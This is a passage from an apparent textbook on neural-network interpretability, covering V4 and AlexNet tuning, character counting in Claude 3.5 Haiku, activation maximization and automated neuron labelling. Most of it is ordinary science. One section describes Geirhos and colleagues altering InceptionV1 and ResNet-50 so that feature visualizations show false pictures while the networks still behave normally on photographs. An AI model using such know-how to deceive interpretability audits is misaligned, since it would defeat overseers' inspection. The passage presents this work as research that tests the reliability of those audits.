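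TI = (sum of Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ)) / (sum of SD(pᵢ) × SD(pⱼ)),

where pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i and the sums run over all pairs of different positions. The score is 1 if the unit has exactly the same preferences everywhere and 0 if its preferences at different positions are unrelated.

Unit 113 did much worse here. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response stayed at 87% of the maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the center dropped almost to zero, so it was responding to different shapes. A plot of its average response against position would not have shown this change. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had median scores close to V4's or higher. Units in the untrained copy scored far lower, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the invariance.

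Photographs confirmed that the fitted model described unit 113 badly. The unit responded best to lines at one orientation, whether they belonged to an object's edge or to a texture. In the third to fifth layers, the well-fitted units more often responded to the boundaries of objects. One responded best to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to pointed tops such as wolves' ears and steeples.

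Units in the deepest layers were still tuned to the shapes, but other properties seemed to matter more. For the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers 2 to 4, four to five times in layers 6 and 7, and more than eight times in the last layer. For example, the output unit for "red wolf" responded more strongly to silhouettes with upward-facing points than to other silhouettes, but a good photograph activated it far more than any silhouette did.

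Pospisil and colleagues also used single AlexNet units to predict the responses of V4 neurons directly. For each of 109 neurons, they compared the best unit with the best version of the curvature model on shapes they had left out of the fit. The curvature model did better for 56 neurons and a network unit did better for 53. The difference was significant for only 21 neurons, 11 in favor of the curvature model and 10 in favor of the unit. AlexNet's advantage is that it can take any photograph as input, while the curvature model needs an isolated shape and a measurement of its boundary.

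These tests don't show how the neurons respond to other kinds of images. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes earlier recordings that used both shapes and textures, including 225 images from Pasupathy and Connor. Some V4 neurons were selective for shapes and others for textures. An experimenter who used only silhouettes could easily have dismissed the texture-selective neurons as unresponsive.

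### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some important properties of text are not visible in any single token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model isn't told how many characters each token contains. To break a line in the right place, it has to track the number of characters so far in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit.

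The Anthropic researchers removed all the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, so the same words appeared at different positions in the line. By the third line, the model predicted breaks well at every width.

They then calculated each learned feature's average activation at each character count. Ten features, from a dictionary of 10 million, had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each is active over its own range. For example, one is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so usually two features are active at once, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

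Before this test, the researchers had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell how the features differed by reading the texts that activated them. Varying the line width also separated features that respond most at the same character count. Three features respond at about 20 to 45 characters, but one does so in lines of any width, another mainly in long lines, and the third mainly when the line is about to end.

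Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Each place cell covers a different stretch of a track, much as each feature covers a range of character counts. The ranges widen at higher counts, which resembles how animals represent larger numbers less precisely. Unlike place cells, which are single neurons, the features are learned directions, and another dictionary might have divided the count differently. To check, the researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes and found features with very similar ranges.

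### A count that follows a curve

After the model's first layer, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream) predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the model stores the count as a distance along a straight line, because the readout measures activity in one direction and doesn't capture how it changes in all the others.

Suppose, for example, that the activity at count c were

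h(c) = (c/50, 3 cos(2πc/50), 3 sin(2πc/50)).

The three numbers trace a spiral that goes around once every 50 characters. The first number alone predicts the count perfectly (R² = 1). But over 150 characters, its variance is 0.75 and the other two have a combined variance of 9, so its direction accounts for only 8% of the total variance.

To find the shape of Claude's representation of the character count, the researchers averaged the activity at each count from 1 to 150 and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the averages trace a twisting curve. The features' tuning curves are further evidence against a straight line. If the averages lay on a straight line, no feature could peak at 50 characters and be inactive at both 10 and 100, because a learned feature applies a threshold to a weighted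 sum, which can only keep rising, keep falling or stay constant along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the curve. First, a straight line would need enormous activations at its far end to keep 150 counts far enough apart, while a curve can separate neighboring counts and keep the overall size of the activity about the same. Second, a curve lets the model rotate one quantity to line up with another. Some of its attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) line up the current count and the line width this way, and they respond when the count is slightly below the width. Different heads respond most at different distances from the end of the line, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

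Fitting so many counts into six dimensions can add a small second bump to a tuning curve. When 150 classifiers were trained, one for each count, each one's average response had a main peak and rose slightly again further away. A second bump therefore need not mean that the model gives the counts at the peak and the bump a shared meaning.

### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that carry it in one early layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

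They also gave the model a false count. In a text wrapped to 50 characters, the last line ended with "called" and had reached 42 characters. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and period, so it didn't fit. The researchers changed the activity a in three neighboring early layers to

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average activity at 42 characters and μ_c the average at another count c. They changed the token before it as well, so that the two counts stayed consistent. Replacing only the part of the activity in the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They demonstrated the replacement on this one text, whereas the removal covered many texts.

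The researchers also found an input that disrupts the counting without any direct change to the model's activity. Some of the attention heads that count characters normally take information from the previous line break. In records of code changes, they also take it from the symbols "@@", where it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length, the heads responded to it there too, and the model predicted the line break less well. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. A few others disrupted the prediction about as badly as "@@" did, and most of those looked like pieces of code.

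### Reproductions in open models

Outsiders can't record activations in Claude, but they can look for the same pattern in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² for a linear readout of the count | Variance of average activity in three dimensions |
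|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more. In the stronger models, the average activity again followed a smooth curve. Llama 3.1 8B has a learned feature that peaks near 62 characters, and Gemma-2-9B has one that peaks near 69. The readout worked best somewhat deeper in these models than in Claude, usually between layers 3 and 6.

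These results support the finding that language models represent their position in a line with a set of tuned features. They don't show that the open models use those features, because the T-Tech researchers recorded activity without changing it. The researchers also used only one line width, so the number of characters since the last break almost determined the number remaining before the next. A feature that peaks 62 characters after the last break also peaks about 88 characters before the next. Repeating the test at a width of 100 would show which number a feature tracks, because a feature that tracks characters since the last break would still peak at 62, while one that tracks characters remaining would peak about 12 characters after the last break.

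### Errors of design

The single line width is an example of a correlated variable, which changes along with the variable the experimenter means to test. Character counts are also correlated with token counts, since tokens in Gurnee and colleagues' texts average about 4.5 characters, so a feature that counted tokens would have a similar tuning curve. To tell the two apart, one can compare lines that reach 40 characters in ten short tokens with lines that reach 40 characters in five long ones. In Claude, the researchers found that the attention heads start with an estimate based on the number of tokens and then correct it for the tokens' lengths, which is good evidence that the model estimates the number of characters.

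A design can also separate variables that the model combines. Gurnee and colleagues first trained readouts for quantities they had chosen themselves, before looking at any learned features, and made little progress. They later concluded they had been looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they had not known to distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at the line breaks.

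Testing too narrow a range of inputs can change the apparent shape of a tuning curve. If the widest lines had been 50 characters, a feature that peaks at 60 would have seemed to increase steadily with the count, and one that starts responding at 100 would have seemed inactive. In InceptionV1, curve detectors in the layers before 3b respond to one range of orientations and more weakly to the range 180° away. A sweep of only 90° around the main peak would miss that second response.

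Steps that are too large cause a similar problem. Sompolinsky and Shapley show the tuning curve of a cat neuron that responded only within about 30° of its best angle. With test gratings 90° apart, there is a one-in-three chance that none would be close enough to that angle to produce a response. It is safer to start with a coarse sweep over the whole range, then take finer steps wherever the response changes quickly.

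Controlled inputs can differ too much from the network's training data. AlexNet was trained on photographs, and 13% of its units did not respond to any of the 362 white silhouettes. Some of these units may respond well to photographs. Artificial inputs can also produce unusually strong responses that are a poor guide to how a unit behaves on ordinary inputs. Researchers can reduce this risk by editing natural inputs, for example by rotating a photograph or putting new line breaks into existing prose.

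It also helps to go back to natural inputs after the sweep. In the layer after 3b, one InceptionV1 unit looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers concluded that the unit was better described as a detector for circles tilted in three dimensions, a kind of tilt that their flat drawings had not varied.

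## Synthesizing the input a unit prefers

Activation maximization creates an input from scratch, so it can reveal responses to things that the experimenter didn't collect photographs of or think to draw. A computer starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that a chosen unit responds more and more strongly. Researchers who work on images also call this feature visualization.

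### The search as an algorithm

Let s(x) be the unit's activation for an image x. The search looks for the x that makes s(x) as large as possible. Training a network changes the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard step:

x ← x + η × ∂s/∂x.

The gradient ∂s/∂x gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter, and η is the step size.

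Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the unit computes ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), so its activation is 1. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step with η = 0.1 moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.4, and the activation rises to 2. If brightness is limited to the range 0 to 1, the search ends with the first pixel white and the second black.

For a unit deep in a network, the gradient changes as the image changes. The search can stop at a local peak, where no small change to the image increases the unit's response even though a very different image would produce a stronger one, so it helps to run the search from several starting images. If the unit's ReLU outputs zero on the starting image, the gradient is also zero and the search cannot start, so experimenters often maximize the value before the ReLU.

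The same procedure works for a direction v if s(x) is the projection v·h. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides this projection by the length of h so that the search can't increase s(x) merely by scaling up every activation in the layer.

### What each constraint adds

Without constraints, the search often produces fine-grained patterns similar to those in adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail. These patterns activate the unit, but a person can learn little from them. Researchers therefore maximize s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty and λ sets its strength, or restrict the search in some other way.

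| Constraint | How it works | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | Subtracts the sum of the squared pixel values | Low contrast wherever a pixel matters little |
| Total variation penalty | Subtracts the differences between neighboring pixels | Smooth areas with few edges |
| Random transformations | Shift, rotate, rescale or crop the image between steps | Patterns that survive small movements |
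| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Hold the amount of coarse and fine detail constant and change only its arrangement | The mix of detail found in photographs |

*SALVE* (2025) combines the first three constraints to make pictures for features learned by a sparse autoencoder. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives typical settings of 2,000 steps on a 224 by 224 pixel image, with random shifts of 26 pixels and a total variation penalty every fourth step. Its pictures for the output units of three image classifiers stayed broadly stable when the strength of the penalties changed. Output units are an easy case, though, because the experimenter already knows which class each one represents.

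*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the fourth constraint through MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization). The paper's claim that this keeps the picture within the range of natural images is too strong, because an image with the Fourier magnitudes of a photograph but random phases looks like cloudy noise.

A strong constraint makes the result ambiguous. Suppose a unit's activation for stripes w pixels wide is 10 − (w − 3)²/2, so it responds most to stripes 3 pixels wide. Wider stripes have fewer edges, so let the penalty on edges be R = 10 − w. The search then settles on a width of 3 + λ. With λ = 3, it produces stripes 6 pixels wide, which give an activation of only 5.5. For a unit that preferred 6-pixel stripes, the search would produce the same picture with no penalty.

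Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this in general terms in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor represents an assumption about which images are likely, and the resulting image doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

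Their own demonstration used a learned feature from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. They adjusted images to activate the feature strongly and also to match a fixed caption, with CLIP scoring the match. In four images, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18 while the caption score rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed greatly. Someone who saw only the last image could easily have concluded that the feature responds to content that came from the caption.

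An experimenter can check for this problem by repeating the search at several penalty strengths and reporting the unit's activation for each picture. Parts of the picture that remain under a weak penalty are better evidence of what the unit responds to than parts that appear only under a strong one.

### Searching within an image model

A generative image model offers another way to keep pictures natural. It turns a list of numbers z, called a code, into an image G(z). The search then changes the code instead of the pixels to maximize s(G(z)).

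The generator learned from photographs which things occur together, so it may put a whole dog around an ear even if the unit responds only to the ear. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched the input codes of a generator, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Their images for a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, lacked the fine patterns that usually appear in such a network's preferred images. The researchers suggest that the generator strongly pulled the search toward natural images.

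Diffusion models make an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. One approach is to search for the text prompt whose images activate the unit most. Zhou and colleagues argue that this restricts the images to what a prompt can express, which is a problem for features that have no name. Their method, EnergyDPS, guides the diffusion model directly. At each step, the model estimates the finished image, and EnergyDPS adjusts the current image slightly to raise the feature's activation for that estimate.

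The aim is to draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 99% of natural images give an activation of 0 and 1% give an activation of 5. With β = 1, the second group receives a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48 and makes up about 60% of the sample. With β = 2, it makes up over 99%. The result is a varied sample of images, not a single extreme one, but it still depends on how well the diffusion model represents p.

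Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid running a separate search for each image. Their method, Vis-Lens, takes CLIP's numerical summaries of photographs and trains a second model to compress them into codes. The training gathers photographs that strongly activate the target around one center and those that suppress it around another. To make a preferred image, the method takes a photograph's code z, moves it toward the center μ for high activation,

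z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

and passes the decoded result to a diffusion model.

The evidence for preferred images of network units comes mainly from two examples. One unit in the middle of an image network seemed to respond to green plants and insects, and Vis-Lens pictures activated it more than those from BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion method. Vis-Lens pictures also activated a unit in a vision transformer more than BrainACTIV's did, though that unit's theme was less clear. Zhao and Wang also made images to raise or lower responses in seven areas of the human brain. Vis-Lens changed the response in the intended direction in every area, while BrainACTIV's images for lowering the response raised it in four. These responses were predicted by another network, not recorded from people who saw the images. Because Vis-Lens learns from photographs what activates a target, it is probably less likely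 than a search over pixels to reveal a preference for something the photographs lack.

### Searching without a gradient

A physiologist can't calculate the gradient of a neuron's response, but an evolutionary search needs only the responses themselves. A common version is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy):

1. Draw a batch of codes from a bell-shaped distribution centered on the current best guess.
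2. Turn the codes into images and record the response to each.
3. Move the center to a weighted average of the codes with the strongest responses.
4. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which the successful codes lay, adjust its overall width, and return to step 1.

The method uses only the order of the responses, so noise matters only if it changes which codes rank highest. Its main drawback is that it needs many inputs. For a code of 4,096 numbers, fully describing the distribution's shape takes about 8.4 million values, so a short experiment can learn that shape only roughly. Physiologists have evolved images for monkey neurons this way, and researchers working on mice have followed the gradient of a network model to find a neuron's "most exciting" image.

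Text poses a different problem. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a token slightly more like another token. The gradient can still suggest which replacements to try. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the predicted effect of a replacement is

(e_new − e_old)·g,

where g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the old token's embedding. If the old embedding is (1, 0), the new one is (0, 2) and g is (0.5, 1.5), the predicted rise is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5.

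If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token text has about a million possible single-token replacements. One gradient calculation is enough to rank them all by their predicted effect on the unit. The computer then runs the model on a few hundred of the most promising texts, keeps the best and repeats. It has to run the model because replacing a token is a large change, and the predictions are reliable only for small ones.

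The synthesized text that most strongly activates a unit is often gibberish. Penalizing text that a language model assigns a low probability makes the result more readable, but creates the same ambiguity as in images. A familiar phrase may appear because the unit responds to it or because the penalty favors common phrases.

### Mapping the response away from the peak

Units with the same preferred input can respond differently to other inputs, even if they also share their least preferred input. Suppose two units each receive two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the second's is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both respond most strongly to (1, 1), with an activation of 1, and least strongly to (0, 0), with an activation of 0. But the image (1, 0) produces an activation of 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second.

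Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this point in *Don't trust your eyes*. They considered a user who knows a unit's strongest and weakest inputs and the activations they produce. For an arbitrary network, no method of predicting the unit's response to a new input can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint of those two activations. The user can't be sure whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a result about guarantees, so it doesn't show that such predictions usually fail in trained networks.

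A simple extension is to search for several peaks at once by maximizing the total activation of a batch of images minus a diversity term, which grows with the similarity between the images. For a polysemantic unit, one image might show a cat and another a car. If the diversity term is too strong, the images will differ in ways that don't matter to the unit, such as background color, or some will activate it only weakly.

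Another approach is to map a level set, the set of all inputs that give the same activation, like a contour line on a map. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, did this for 360 units in a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small misleading changes. They first found a preferred image x* for each unit and then looked for images with a chosen activation c by minimizing

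|s(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), x*).

D measures how different the two images look. A positive β gives an image close to the peak, and a negative β gives one far from it.

Searches from random starting points ended further from x* than searches that began at x*, about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far in two of the middle layers and by a larger ratio in later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several separate peaks. Their conclusion assumes that a search starting at one peak can reach every image connected to it at the same activation, but a search that got stuck would give the same result.

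They also compared the farthest and nearest images around a single peak. In the layer before the output, the farthest was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest, so the response fell at fairly similar rates in all directions. The ratio was much larger in the middle layers, where some changes to the image lowered a unit's response much faster than others.

In monkeys, Wang and Ponce made 90 two-dimensional maps of responses around evolved images. Sharp, isolated peaks were more common in later visual areas than in the primary visual cortex, and the network showed a similar trend from early to late layers. At one site, images along the contour at 80% of the maximum response varied through almost the full circle of hues, while the object kept roughly the same round shape. Along other contours, the images changed in ways that were hard to describe.

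Tausani and colleagues designed Stretch-and-Squeeze, which uses CMA-ES to search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while changing a unit's activation as little as possible. It keeps an image unless another does at least as well on both goals and better on one. With the goals reversed, the method finds small changes to the reference image that destroy the response.

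They applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using each unit's preferred image as the reference. The search for tolerated changes started from random codes, and the search for destructive changes started from the preferred image. The images that preserved most of the response had an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, more than the median distance between two ImageNet photographs, and lowered the activation by 34%. The images designed to destroy the response were at a distance of only 72 but lowered the activation by 111%, to below zero, so distance from the preferred image predicts the response poorly.

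Most of the changes behind the figure of 271 affected brightness and contrast, which alter every pixel at once, so the figure is less surprising than it sounds. When Tausani and colleagues measured the difference in a middle layer instead of in the pixels, the method mainly changed texture and color. When they measured it in a late layer, the method changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

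They then asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognized the adversarially trained network's preferred images about as well as photographs, which suggests that its units respond to much the same things as people do. But people recognized the stretched images less well, especially when the stretching was done in deeper layers, and testing only preferred images would not have shown this difference.

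### Whether everything in the picture drives the unit

The main argument for activation maximization is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs might be responding to the whole head, an ear or a watermark in the corner. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah argues that anything in a synthesized picture is there because it made the unit respond more, so a picture of a complete head means the unit detects a complete head. If the unit were responding to a watermark, the picture would contain one.

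The argument works best for a search over pixels with weak constraints. Olah acknowledges that constraints complicate it. A generator complicates it further, since a head can appear around an ear simply because the two go together in photographs. The argument also doesn't apply to things missing from the picture. A search that reaches a peak for dog heads doesn't show whether watermarks form a separate, lower peak. One direct test is to cover parts of the finished picture and measure how far the activation falls.

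Geirhos and colleagues showed that the pictures can be completely misleading if someone alters the network. They built a six-unit circuit in InceptionV1. Its output unit copied the feather unit's responses to photographs but produced a picture of a doughnut. Another unit was a classifier trained to tell photographs from the images that occur during activation maximization, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. Given a photograph, the circuit blocked the signal from the doughnut unit and let the feather signal through, and given a synthetic image, it did the opposite. Doing this for every output unit reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa.

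Activation maximization usually drives units far beyond the activations that photographs produce. In a second method, which needed no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added parts to a layer of ResNet-50 that switched on only at these extreme levels. Activation maximization then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in the layer, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

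The researchers acknowledge that few networks will contain such circuits, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesized a picture for each output class and compared the activity it produced in every layer with the activity produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The similarity between a synthetic picture and photographs of its own class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat produced activity no more like that of a cat photograph than that of an airplane photograph.

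This is good evidence that the pictures are unusual inputs, but weaker evidence that they give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. The comparison covers whole layers, so a picture could contain the feature the unit responds to along with much that photographs lack. It also tested only output units, which are the furthest from the pixels. In the study of curve detectors, which are not output units, the synthesized curves agreed with the results from photographs and drawings.

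A handful of the most activating photographs can't guarantee correct predictions either, so the mathematical result gives no reason to replace synthesized pictures with them. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work showing that someone can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. They accept that synthesized pictures are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis or to audit a network that somebody else trained.

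### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw example images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were either photographs or synthetic images made with a 2017 method by Olah and colleagues.

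In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 participants, and experts did no better than beginners. The new images were also photographs, which may have made them easier to match with other photographs.

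*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understand what causes a unit to activate, which should have favored synthetic pictures. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different square covered, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The online experiment divided 250 participants equally among five conditions. Those who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, probably because people can often guess that covering the main object matters more. Those who saw synthetic pictures were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or a mixture of the two did almost the same. Synthetic pictures helped a little, but there was no sign that they gave people a better grasp of causes than photographs did.

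These results are now mostly of historical interest, since researchers have developed new ways to make the pictures and found a flaw in the first kind of test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used that test to compare nine models and found that larger models, or models trained on more data, were no easier to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that activated the unit moderately. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. But participants were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

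The flaw matters most when comparing models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer does better when both are measured from these new baselines. But process of elimination can't fully explain why participants did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues also showed participants a single strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones, and they were still right more often with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic picture (65%).

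People seem to find pictures from newer methods clearer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test with covered squares in which 174 participants saw pictures from MACO, pictures from the 2017 method, or no pictures. The type of picture significantly affected how often they were right, but the test used only output-layer units, which represent familiar classes. *VITAL* (2025), which matches synthetic pictures to the statistics of real images, received far more high ratings than competing methods in a study with 58 participants.

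Zhou and colleagues tested their diffusion method on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common theme, without knowing which method had made it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the diffusion method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92. The raters did not predict activations or rate sets of real photographs for comparison. A diffusion model could score well by making attractive, coherent pictures even when the feature has no clear theme. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may favor natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the model.

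Colin and colleagues also found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They showed participants a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph, so their study doesn't compare synthetic pictures with photographs. Among six vision transformers, participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, but their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another. They were also worst at pointing to where DINOv2's features would be active in a new photograph. Their median score was 71, where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for a model of similar size trained on labelled images.

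## Writing a description of a unit and testing it

A written description of a unit, usually called a label, is a hypothesis about how the unit will respond to inputs that nobody has tried yet. If the label is "years", the unit should activate for "1847" and "2013" but not for "pizza". A label is too broad if some of the inputs it covers don't activate the unit, and too narrow if the unit also activates for inputs that the label leaves out.

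Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Here we use the label to predict when the unit activates, so precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. (The earlier lamp example used the unit's activation to predict whether an input fit the label, which swaps the two names.) A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

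### Labels written by GPT-4

A language model has far too many units for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work by having GPT-4 label the units of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model:

1. GPT-4 reads texts together with the unit's activation at each token and writes a short label. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the model in this role the explainer.
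2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some other texts, and predicts the unit's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²),

where p̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose the true activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label missed one of the two responses. A label can therefore score well without explaining a unit's weaker activity.

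OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 units. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels. They also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to a label and revised it after seeing how the unit responded to them. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same loop.

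In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence using each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

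The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One unit labelled "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels did carry some information, since their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while labels paired with random units scored zero.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to". As Huang and colleagues point out, the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. The tester has to choose a meaning before looking at the results, because otherwise almost any response can seem to fit.

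### Why a broad label and a narrow label can score the same

A label could score above 0.8 and still fail this often because the score came from only ten texts. Five contained the unit's strongest activations, and the other five were chosen at random.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for the years 1900 to 1999 and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the five top texts all mention years from the 1990s, which are the most common in the collection, and the five random texts mention no years. The labels "years" and "years in the 1990s" then both predict every activation correctly for these ten texts.

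Suppose the experimenter tests both labels on 10,000 new tokens. Of these, 50 are years from the 1990s, 50 are other years from the 20th century, and 100 are years from other centuries.

| Label | Correlation on the ten texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation on 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Years" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| "Years in the 1990s" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

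The larger sample shows that both labels are flawed, but the correlation and F1 still don't show whether a label covers too much or too little. Precision and recall do, so the experimenter can use them to decide how to change the label.

The ten-text test is especially weak at catching broad labels. If 1% of texts mention a year from another century, the chance that five random texts include any of them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Huang and colleagues make the same argument using a label that covers both "2000" and "2001" for a unit that responds only to "2000". They solve this by taking test inputs directly from the label, so about half of them contain "2001".

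### What the main scores miss

Researchers have since added several other scores. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of classification test. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. A third score compares numerical summaries of the label and the texts, so it doesn't need a language model to judge the label.

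| Score | What the experimenter does | Error it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the activation at each token from the label | A label that is too broad, if the sample has few near misses |
| Detection | Uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the unit | The wrong word within the right text, or a label that is too broad |
| Generation | Makes new inputs from the label and records the unit | A label that is too narrow |
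| Effect on output | Changes the unit's activity and checks what the model does | A wrong account of which inputs activate the unit |

Detection usually compares activating texts with random ones, so a description that is too broad can still score well. For the unit that responds to the 20th century, the description "years" would score almost perfectly, since few random texts contain a year of any kind. Generation can give a high score to a description that is too narrow. Every text written to fit "years in the 1990s" would activate the unit, but none would show that it also responds to 1923.

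Huang and colleagues tested how units affect the output of GPT-2 XL. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", replaced the activations of selected units with the values from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They ran similar tests for numbers and verbs. On most tasks, units chosen by their labels did about as well as randomly chosen units. Units whose activations closely followed the relevant words did much better, so the poor result was due at least partly to the labels. Changing one unit did not have the expected effect in any task, so even a unit with a correct label may have little influence alone.

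### Several labels for one unit

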